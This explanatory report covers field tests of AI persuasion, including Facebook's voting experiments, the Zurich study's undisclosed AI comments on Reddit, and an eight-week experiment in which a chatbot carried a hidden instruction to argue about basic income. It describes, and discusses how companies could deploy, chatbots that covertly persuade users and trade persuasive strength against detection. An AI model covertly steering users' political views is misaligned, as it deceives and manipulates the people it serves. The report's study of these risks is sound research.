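# Field testing AI persuasion and agents: lessons from the Facebook experiments and other platform-scale studies

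## What a field test of an AI system's social abilities is

In most experiments on whether chatbots can change political views, researchers pay participants to discuss a policy with a chatbot that has been instructed to persuade them. Someone who asks a chatbot at home for help with a household budget may never encounter politics, or may see only a sentence or two in favour of a universal basic income (a regular cash payment from the government to everyone) within an answer about rent and groceries. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) created both situations within one group of American voters. A single assigned conversation moved opinions on basic income about ten times as far as eight weeks of passing remarks.

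Persuasion is one of an AI system's social capabilities, meaning its ability to affect what people believe, feel or do through conversation or other contact. Comforting a lonely user is another, and so is haggling with a seller by email on a user's behalf. A field test measures an ability of this kind while people go about their ordinary business, as opposed to during a task that researchers have set. The method is older than chatbots. Social platforms have run field tests on millions of people, most of whom did not know it. The main experiments, in order of date:

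- November 2010: Facebook showed a voting reminder to about 60 million US users, as Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, reported.
- January 2012: Facebook hid some emotional posts from about 700,000 users for a week, a study published in 2014 that Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a textbook section, recounts.
- November 2012: Facebook repeated the voting experiment at a presidential election, as Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, reported.
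- November 2024 to March 2025: University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum without telling its members, by the dates in Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.
- August to September 2026: Velez and colleagues ran their eight-week chatbot experiment on 3,160 people.

### Survey experiments, field tests and A/B tests

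In a survey experiment, recruited and usually paid participants complete an assigned task, such as one conversation with a chatbot, and answer questions. The researcher picks the topic and makes sure that everyone in the treated group is exposed to the argument. This control makes the design attractive but also limits it. As Velez and colleagues point out, the experiment measures how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation is under way, but not how often one would start.

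Such a study gives up ecological validity, which is how far the conditions of a study match those in which the behaviour normally occurs. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of experimenting on social media and extends the term to include whether researchers measure the behaviour they care about and whether the participants resemble the people they want to learn about. Its running example is a warning label on false posts. In a survey experiment, people look at labelled and unlabelled posts in a questionnaire and report how likely they would be to share each one. On a live platform, researchers count the shares. Someone who ticks "unlikely" in a questionnaire may still share the post when nobody has asked her to think about it.

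Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate survey experiments high on control and low on ecological validity. They rate tests on live platforms high on ecological validity, but outsiders who run such tests have little control over who sees what. The researchers chose the ratings by judgement and discussion, using a three-step scale, so the ratings are a sensible ordering rather than a measurement.

An A/B test is a randomized comparison of two versions of a product. A company might give half of a chatbot's users a warmer tone for two weeks while the other half keep the old one, then check which half came back more often. This is a field test too, since people are using the product as they normally would. It differs from other field tests in that the product's owner runs it, usually to decide what to ship. It can be hard to distinguish from research. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock,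 who wrote up the emotional contagion study, presented it as one of the tests that Facebook continually runs on its News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that users see. The Zurich team, by contrast, had no access to Reddit's internal systems and had to post comments through ordinary user accounts.

Many studies are only partly field tests. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service and let participants use it for whatever they liked, as in a field test. But participants knew they were in a study, and they earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

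The US standards agency, NIST, uses the term even more loosely, defining field testing as an evaluation of an AI system's good and bad effects under regular use "in pseudo-real world conditions". It distinguishes this from model testing, which checks that an application does what its maker claims, and from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Red teaming can show that a chatbot will write a manipulative message when pushed, but not directly whether it does so in regular use, which NIST wants to test in the field with several thousand people. A pilot that NIST (2025) reported combined all three kinds of testing and drew on expert judgements and the testers' own perceptions, neither of which shows whether a system changed anyone's mind. Readers can therefore learn little from the term "field test" alone, and need to check what people were doing when the AI system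 reached them and what the researchers then measured.

### Random assignment and the size of an effect

People who talk politics with a chatbot probably already cared more about politics than people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would mix up the chatbot's influence with earlier differences. Random assignment removes this problem because chance alone determines who gets the treatment, such as a persuasive chatbot or an altered feed. The groups are then alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later gap too large to be luck must come from the treatment.

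The people who don't receive the treatment form the control group. It takes some care to make sure the treatment is the only difference between the groups. When Facebook hid emotional posts from some users, it also hid a similar share of posts, picked at random, from the control users. Otherwise nobody could have separated the effect of a less emotional feed from the effect of seeing fewer posts.

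Suppose 1,000 people get a chatbot that argues for a policy and another 1,000 get one that does not, and afterwards 430 of the first group and 400 of the second support the policy. The effect is 3 percentage points, from 40% to 43%, or a relative increase of 7.5%, which sounds more impressive. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Bond and colleagues write that one version of Facebook's reminder made users 2.08% more likely to click an "I Voted" button, but the two shares were 20.04% and 17.96%. That is a difference of 2.08 percentage points and a relative increase of nearly 12%.

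Many surveys use a rating scale instead of a yes-or-no question. Say the same 2,000 people rate the policy from 1 to 5, and the control group averages 3.00 and the treated group 3.14. Whether that 0.14-point difference is large depends on how much people's answers vary. The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation (SD); in a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. If the SD here is 1.4 rating points, the effect is 0.14 ÷ 1.4, or 0.1 SD. Dividing by the SD lets readers compare studies that used different questions and scales.

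The assigned conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues had an effect of 0.36 SD, and the eight weeks of covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD. When the researchers turned one of their rating questions into a yes-or-no vote, the shifts were 21 percentage points and 1 point. SDs don't convert to percentage points at a fixed rate, because the shift in votes depends on how many people were close to switching sides. SDs can also be hard to picture. In the emotional contagion study, hiding positive posts lowered users' own positive language by 0.02 SD, or about one fewer positive word per thousand.

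In field tests, people often don't receive the treatment they were assigned, a problem that survey experiments mostly avoid. A user with a persuasive chatbot may never raise the subject, and a user due to get an election-day message may not open the app. The intent-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcomes between people assigned to a treatment and people not assigned to it, whether or not the treatment reached them. Jones and colleagues estimated this effect at 0.24 percentage points of turnout for the 2012 voting experiment. About two-thirds of the people in their analysis had logged in to Facebook on election day. Dividing 0.24 by the share who logged in gives an effect of roughly 0.35 points on those people, assuming the message had no effect on anyone who didn't log in.

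Comparing only the users who logged in would have undone the randomization in this case. The treatment included a phone notification for some users, which drew people to Facebook, so the treated users who logged in differed slightly from the untreated users who did, including in age. Someone who asks what a company would gain by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions needs the intent-to-treat effect, which includes users the treatment never reached, while someone who asks how strong the argument is once heard needs the rescaled effect.

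### Consent and oversight

Informed consent is agreement to take part in a study, given freely by someone who knows what it involves and its risks. Participants in the eight-week experiment consented at the start, after the researchers told them they might encounter persuasive information. In the emotional contagion study, the researchers counted each user's acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Bit by Bit lists this as one of the two main causes of the outcry that followed.

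Debriefing means telling participants after a study what the researchers did and why, and correcting any deception. It matters most when participants did not consent. After the Reddit experiment, the Zurich team wrote to the forum's moderators, and about a month later the moderators told the members.

An institutional review board (IRB) is the committee that reviews research on people at a US institution. In other countries it is usually called an ethics committee. The board at the University of California, San Diego, approved the 2012 voting experiment. Two Cornell University researchers worked on the emotional contagion study, but Cornell's board decided that the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

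The Common Rule is the US federal regulation that protects human subjects in research the government funds or conducts. Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow it. Verma (2014), the editor of the journal that published the emotional contagion study, acknowledged this in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, but still called it a matter of concern that Facebook's practices may have fallen short of the rule's principles on consent and opting out.

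### The conflict between realism and choice

Consent requires telling people about a test before it starts, which can change how they behave. A user who knows that a chatbot may be trying to persuade her can discount its arguments or give the answers she thinks the researchers want. Psychologists call a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being observed a Hawthorne effect. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that testing unaware users limits this effect, but they rate such tests lower on ethical compliance, partly because the users have not consented.

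The Zurich team said it did not disclose that an AI wrote the comments because doing so "would have rendered the study unfeasible". In *META*, the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team (2025), replied that people do not come to the forum "to be experimented upon". The problem is hard because they can both be right. The harm may also extend beyond the people who took part. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust.

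Velez and colleagues took a middle course, warning participants about persuasive information in general but not telling them that the chatbot had been instructed to argue about basic income. They name the participants' awareness as one reason the experiment may understate what a determined company could achieve. Nobody knows by how much, because the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

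## Deciding whether a survey experiment is enough

Field tests are slow, and the most realistic ones give participants little say over what happens to them. Before planning one, it helps to know how much a survey experiment can settle. Survey experiments can settle a good deal about AI persuasion. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can change what someone thinks, and can often get them to sign a petition or give money as well.

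### What chatbots can do once a conversation starts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues, chatted with one of 19 AI models, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid. On average across versions of the test, participants' opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

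With so many participants, the researchers could compare dozens of ways of setting up a chatbot. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Giving it information about the participant added less than half a point. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it is first built, mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, while the researchers predicted a gain of only 1.6 points from ten times the computing power. They estimated that the most persuasive combination they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, but that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

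An effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a good human persuader would achieve. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in four experiments, where AI models and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. AI models beat randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 points, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

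The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while a model sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. That finding matters for field tests because few people who ask a chatbot about something other than politics will get 294 words of political argument in reply.

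The last of the four experiments measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI model or with a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, participants had a conversation of about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition on a separate website by giving their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

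The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Of eight strategies, instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between the two kinds of effect, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Still, a survey experiment meant to predict behaviour should include some measure of it.

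Effects on opinions also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the comparison with human experts, the AI models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

All these participants were paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear how far people would sustain demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey, and called this a critical bottleneck for AI persuasion in the real world.

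### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to measure that bottleneck. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The final sample was more Democratic and more likely to vote than the electorate, which shows that a field test can have a realistic setting and still have an unrepresentative sample.

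The researchers' chatbot worked much like a commercial one, with web search, voice and file uploads, and ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks they got used to the service by doing weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose a little, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then divided 3,160 active participants at random into three groups:

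- In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's existing view of universal basic income.
- In the control group (1,106 people), the chatbot had no such instruction.
- In the single-conversation group (632 people), participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

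The other two groups also had a chat in the final survey, about their impressions of autumn, so that the subject of the chat was the only difference.

Under the hidden instruction, when a conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes or a similar subject, the chatbot was to mention basic income in passing and add "one or two sentences making the case" for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and it could not bring up basic income if no natural opening came up. A second AI model checked each mention, and if a closing paragraph seemed forced, the system deleted it before the participant saw it.

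Besides the general warning about persuasive information, the researchers told participants at enrolment how long the study would last, what it paid and what the first tasks involved. The ethics boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt, meaning it did not need full board review. The researchers also set up automatic alerts for sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could step in.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. So on 9 September they added an economics story to each user's daily news digest, and a week later they added suggestions for economic topics to the home page. All three groups got both features, which kept the comparison fair. Even with these additions, only 60% of the covert group had seen a mention by the end. Reaching that many people at the earlier pace would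 have taken another 11 weeks.

Basic income came up in only about 3,100 of the covert group's 92,308 conversations. The 2025 experiments had collected more than 91,000 conversations that were persuasive from the start. A field test would take a very long time to produce enough conversations to compare eight rhetorical strategies.

The eight-week covert campaign had an effect of 0.034 SD and the single open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD, both measured on a three-question scale about basic income. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from just below zero to 0.069, so the ten-to-one ratio between the two effects is imprecise. At the top of that range, the open conversation's effect would be about five times as large as the covert campaign's, and at the bottom the covert campaign would have had essentially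 no effect.

Participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by about 0.12 to 0.13 SD. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company trying this would suffer commercially. The evidence for that is weak, since the covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the service about as much. But participants needed ten conversations a week to collect their $4, which gave annoyed users a reason to stay that paying customers would lack.

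### Why the effect was so small

A chatbot can fail to persuade because its argument rarely reaches anyone or because the argument has little effect on the people it reaches. The experiment lets researchers estimate how much each contributed.

The chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income but hedged, so Velez and colleagues measured the share of participants who had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side. Among those who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised this share by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this increase, as with the 2012 voting experiment, gives an effect of 0.068 SD for the people reached. This assumes that the hidden instruction worked only through such conversations.

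If each person reached had responded as strongly as people did to the open conversation, the overall effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD.

| Situation | Share reached | Effect on those reached (SD) | Overall effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the open conversation | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| About half are reached, with the same strength | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| What the covert chatbot achieved | 0.51 | 0.068 | 0.034 |

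The effect halves from the first row to the second, then falls to about a fifth of that in the third. Rare openings accounted for the smaller drop in this experiment, although they get most of the attention in discussions of AI persuasion. They would account for more of the reduction in ordinary use, where nobody pays people to chat or adds economics stories to their digest.

The models themselves were persuasive enough. In a separate survey experiment on Prolific, an open conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. But in the covert conversations, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of only 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat, and they appeared inside answers about other topics.

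An earlier test on the same platform falls between the two designs. For about a week in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they had secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 SD. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table because the topic and the comparison were different. But it suggests that hiding the aim of an argument need not weaken it if people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

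Timing also accounts for some of the fivefold gap. Participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, but they might have seen a passing remark about basic income weeks before the final survey. Velez and colleagues separately analyzed people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of that survey and estimated an effect of 0.14 SD on those reached. Taken at face value, this would mean that the weaker message reduced the effect by a factor of about 2.6 and fading reduced it by a further factor of about 2. This split is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data and because participants' own choice of topics determined who was included.

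The experiment does not settle whether a more talkative chatbot would have persuaded more people. The researchers used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations each, against 0.78 in the lowest third, yet their opinions moved no further. However, the average effect was so small that the test could not rule out a benefit from extra openings as large as that effect.

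### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies. The conclusion is well supported for the case they tested, in which a company quietly adds one instruction to a general-purpose chatbot. Whether it applies to other cases depends on the study's design choices, some of which made persuasion easier and some harder.

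The study covered a single issue on which few Americans have firm views, chosen because such views should be easy to move and because everyday questions about money and work would provide openings. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion, so a covert campaign on abortion would have very few openings. A company could instead tilt its chatbot to the left or right on everything, which would create many more openings but also leave traces across many topics for outside auditors to find.

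The instruction was deliberately restrained. A blunter one might have persuaded more people, but it would also have been easier to spot, so a company has to trade persuasive strength against secrecy. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 SD more likely than the chat about autumn to be an attempt to persuade them, about twelve times the difference that the covert chatbot produced.

The researchers also did not train their models to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. Nobody has tested whether the same method would make a two-sentence aside in an answer about groceries more persuasive.

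Participants also knew they were in a study that might contain persuasion, and a weekly survey asked them about basic income, so some may have guessed that the persuasion was about basic income. They had used the chatbot for only a month before the covert phase began, while many people have relied on a commercial one for years and may trust it more. The researchers dropped a second follow-up survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the covert effect lasted, though the weekly surveys showed no sign that it was building up.

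The largest gap is that the eight-week experiment did not cover operators who send the first message. The user always opened the conversation and chose the subject. An operator who writes first can choose both the audience and the topic, as the Zurich researchers did when they posted on Reddit. In their comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. The share of people such an operator reaches depends on how many reply, and the experiment provides no estimate of the reply rate.

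However, getting people to reply costs money. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion is easy compared with getting someone's attention. The article cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful for a campaign but modest given how little the argument itself costs to produce.

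### Close elections and growing use

Small effects can decide close votes, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, and this is the main objection to reading the results as reassuring. On their yes-or-no version of the question, covert persuasion moved about 1 person in 100 to the chatbot's side. If 30% of voters used a chatbot that covertly favored yes before a referendum, the yes share would rise by 0.3 percentage points and the margin between yes and no by 0.6, enough to reverse a very tight result.

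Two things weaken this calculation. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could be zero. The chatbot in the experiment also argued against each participant's own view, so nearly everyone could move toward its position. A company that wanted a yes vote would direct many of its arguments at people who already intended to vote yes.

The share of people reached, however, may be rising. Velez and colleagues based their view that political conversations are rare partly on figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. A broader category, covering anything that touched on politics, public policy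 or social issues, made up 5.75%. On Velez and colleagues' own platform, 0.74% of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms.

These figures are shares of conversations, but the risk depends on how many people have such conversations. At 0.51%, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks, so a large share of regular users would do so at least once over a year.

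Political conversations also cluster around elections, when they matter most. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, around ten times the September share. About 10% touched on politics more broadly. There was a smaller rise during the spring primaries. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compares eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later and estimates that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20%. That share was about half a percent in the spring, but it used a narrower definition of politics than Anthropic's 10% figure, so comparing the two can't show a trend.

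Most of these users wanted information. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic reports that users asked Claude for help choosing far more often when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure, which get little news coverage. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes voters who use chatbots this way.

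Velez and colleagues expect the people who bring up politics with a chatbot to be the most engaged and the hardest to move, but a voter who photographs a ballot and asks about two unfamiliar judges does not fit that description. This voter has few existing opinions about the judges and has started a conversation devoted to them, which is much closer to the open conversation in the survey than to a remark about basic income in a household budget. If a chatbot secretly favored one judge, 0.068 SD would probably underestimate its effect on that voter. No one has yet measured how much chatbot answers change votes in such races, and the usage figures all come from one company's product.

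### A rule for choosing

A survey experiment measures what a system can do once a conversation starts. It is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new model argues better than the previous one, whether a safeguard weakens its arguments, or whether an instruction makes it less truthful. A field test of those questions would take longer and give less precise results.

Predicting the effect on a population requires field data on how often such conversations happen, but these data need not come from an experiment. Anthropic counted election conversations in its ordinary records without trying to persuade anybody. A developer can multiply the effect from a survey experiment by the share of users reached, according to such records. For basic income, that would have given an effect of 0.18 SD. If the result is too small to matter, the developer can stop there and spare people a covert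 test.

If the figure is large enough to cause concern, the remaining question is how well the message works when people come across it while doing something else. For basic income, the calculation would have been about five times too high, and only the field experiment could show that. The calculation could also be too low, because a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year may have more influence than a stranger in a ten-minute survey. Neither the surveys nor an eight-week trial has tested a relationship that long.

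## How many people a test needs: the Facebook voting experiments

Velez and colleagues compared 2,566 people and could only just distinguish the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion from zero. Other field tests are likely to face the same difficulty, because effects in ordinary use tend to be small, and small effects take many people to detect. Facebook's voting experiments are the best guide to how many people are needed. Each included tens of millions of people, and the researchers could still barely detect an effect on voting.

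### The 2010 experiment

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook randomly divided the American adults who visited its website into three groups:

- 60,055,176 people saw a box above their News Feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had.
- 611,044 people saw the same box without the pictures.
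- 613,096 people saw no box.

Public US voting records show who voted, but not for whom. Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million of the users to these records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the box with friends' faces than among people who saw no box, with a standard error of 0.17 points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when chance is the only source of error. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value about 19 times in 20. Here, that range is 0.06 to 0.72 points.

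People who saw the box without faces voted at the same rate as people who saw nothing, which Bond and colleagues took as a reason to doubt appeals that contain only information. But the standard error of that comparison was 0.28 percentage points, so the data were also compatible with an effect as large as 0.39 points. The direct comparison between the two boxes is better evidence that the faces had an effect. People who saw the box with faces voted at a rate 0.39 points higher than people who saw the one without, with a standard error of 0.17.

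The researchers estimated that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends of the people who saw it. Micah Sifry, in Mother Jones' *Facebook Wants You to Vote Today* (2014), wrote that it had raised turnout by "at least 340,000", but the data don't support the "at least". The researchers got the 60,000 by scaling the 0.39-point effect up to the whole country, so it is as uncertain as the effect. At 0.06 points the message would have produced about 9,000 direct votes, and at 0.72 points about 111,000. That range doesn't include any error in the scaling.

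The experiment included 61 million people but was still imprecise because one of the groups being compared was small. Only a tenth of the 61 million had matched voting records, and only 1% of users were in the group that saw no box. If the matched users were divided in the same way as everyone else, about 63,000 of them were in that group, and adding more people who saw a box could not make up for its size.

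### The 2012 replication

Facebook repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Jones and colleagues expected a smaller effect, since more people vote in presidential elections anyway and campaigns are already trying to reach those who might not. This time Facebook tested two treatments, a banner much like the 2010 box and News Feed stories saying that particular friends had voted. It assigned 96% of users to both, 2% to the banner only, 1% to the stories only and 1% to neither. It chose this uneven split so that most people would have the same experience on election day.

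The researchers matched 15,060,897 users to voting records from 13 states by name, state and date of birth. Turnout was 74.08% among those assigned to both treatments and 73.91% among those assigned to neither. The gap of 0.17 points had a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.4, so it could easily have been chance.

They then adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, because past voting predicts future voting and the small untreated group apparently had slightly more regular voters in it by chance. After the adjustment, the estimate was 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44. The result became statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to luck by the usual standard, mainly because the estimate rose. The interval was only about a tenth narrower. This correction is legitimate, but a researcher who tries several adjustments and keeps the one with the clearest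 result will sooner or later find an effect that isn't there. It is safer to choose the adjustment before seeing the outcome.

To estimate a national total, Jones and colleagues multiplied 0.24 points by the 14.5 million treated users with matched records, then divided by 0.40, because the 13 states hold about 40% of US registered voters. This gives roughly 90,000 direct votes. They added 180,000 votes from close friends, for a total of 270,000. Repeating the calculation with the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of 11,000 to 160,000 direct votes. The method assumes that people in the other 37 states responded like people in these 13, and that the message had no effect on users without matched records.

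The 2010 analysis covered people who logged in on election day. The researchers could not limit the 2012 analysis to the 10.2 million people who logged in that day, because phone notifications had drawn some treated users to Facebook. The company had not recorded which users were eligible for a notification, so nobody could correct for this afterwards. *Supporting Information for Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, by Jones, Bond and colleagues, reports that among people who logged in, those assigned to the banner were 37.8 years old on average and the others 37.9.

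Even an age difference of a tenth of a year could matter when the effect is only 0.24 points, because it suggests that the groups may also differ in ways nobody measured. The researchers therefore used everyone with a matched record, since the groups' ages agreed in that sample. That diluted the effect, and software bugs may have diluted it further. A Facebook spokesman told Mother Jones that bugs had kept the button from many users that day.

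A chatbot test can go wrong in the same way. If the new version sends reminders or is nicer to talk to, it will change who opens the app. The developer should log who was due to get each message and compare everyone assigned to each version, whether or not they opened the app.

### The sample-size formula

Someone planning a test has to decide how small an effect it should be able to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is

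n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who would take the measured action, such as voting, without the treatment, and d is the effect, written as a proportion. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, so if the treatment does nothing, the test will still show an effect one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists, at 80%.

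For the 2012 experiment, p is 0.74, so p(1 − p) is 0.1924, and d is 0.0024. The squared bracket is about 7.85. The formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 0.1924 ÷ 0.00000576, or about 525,000 people in each group, more than a million in all. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

For a rating scale, where the effect d is measured in standard deviations, the p(1 − p) term drops out, leaving 15.7 ÷ d². The table applies these formulas to some of the effects discussed so far, assuming 74% turnout and no adjustment for earlier behaviour.

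| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one open conversation about basic income) | 120 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of covert persuasion) | 13,600 |
| 0.39 points of turnout (the 2010 estimate) | 199,000 |
| 0.24 points of turnout (the 2012 estimate) | 525,000 |
| 0.12 points of turnout (half the 2012 estimate) | 2,100,000 |

Velez and colleagues used far fewer than 13,600 people per group. Comparing the final averages of groups that size would give a standard error of about 0.040 SD, but they report 0.018, presumably because their analysis adjusts for each participant's earlier opinion of basic income. That improves precision about as much as having five times as many people. A developer who can ask people the same question before and after a test should therefore do so, even if the first survey is inconvenient. But this won't make every test precise enough.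 With a standard error of 0.018, the smallest effect they could expect to detect with 80% power was 0.05 SD, larger than the effect they found.

The calculation changes when the groups are unequal, as Facebook's were. The standard error of the gap between two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ is

√[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

In 2012 the untreated group had 150,139 people with matched records and the treated group had 14,458,236. With turnout at 74%, the standard error is 0.114 percentage points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 0.17-point estimate runs from −0.05 to +0.39, which matches the published interval apart from rounding. Nearly all of the error comes from the small size of the untreated group. If Facebook had treated ten times as many people, the standard error would still have been 0.113. If it had split the same 15 million people in half, the standard error would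 have been 0.023, about a fifth as large.

When one group is very large, the small one needs only half the number in the formula, or about 262,000 people to detect a difference of 0.24 points. Either the treated group or the control group can be the small one, so a planner can keep the treated group small to limit how many people a risky treatment reaches.

A test with too few people can also make an effect look bigger than it is. With the 2010 standard error of 0.17, only an estimate of at least 0.33 points would have been statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.24, the experiment had roughly a 30% chance of detecting it, and could have done so only by overestimating it. The 2010 estimate of 0.39 points may well be too high for this reason. Jones and colleagues got a lower figure, although chance could easily explain the difference between the two years' estimates.

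### A large experiment with a small survey

Sifry's article also revealed a 2012 Facebook experiment. According to the article, Facebook put more hard news at the top of 1.9 million users' feeds in the three months before the election without telling them, and turnout rose from 64% to more than 67%.

Solomon Messing, the Facebook data scientist who ran the test, later described it in a book chapter, *Social News and Civic Engagement*, with somewhat different numbers. From 26 August, about 1.12 million users had a News Feed that moved up news links shared by their friends, while another 560,000 kept the normal feed. The analysis excludes a third group, whose feeds moved news down. People with the altered feed saw about 40% more public-affairs stories in their top three positions. After the election, Facebook invited most of these users to take a survey, and 70.9% of respondents with the altered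 feed said they had voted, compared with 68.9% of those with the normal feed.

The turnout figure was self-reported, as Sifry had noted, and came from the 1% of invited people who responded, about 8,300 with the altered feed and 4,000 without. With samples this size, the standard error is about 1 point, so an effect had to be near 2 points to be detectable. A 2-point effect would be about eight times that of an election-day banner with friends' faces, from a change that never mentioned voting. The estimate is probably inflated, though it could be true because the altered feed lasted for more than two months and the banner for a day. Messing's chapter calls the evidence "highly preliminary" and warns that the real effect may be much smaller.

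Self-reports add a problem that a larger sample can't fix. More news about an election might make people more likely to say they voted without making them more likely to vote. In 2010, showing friends' faces raised clicks on the "I Voted" button by about five times as many percentage points as it raised actual turnout. Messing found no sign that the altered feed changed who answered the survey, but respondents used Facebook more and were more political than those who ignored it.

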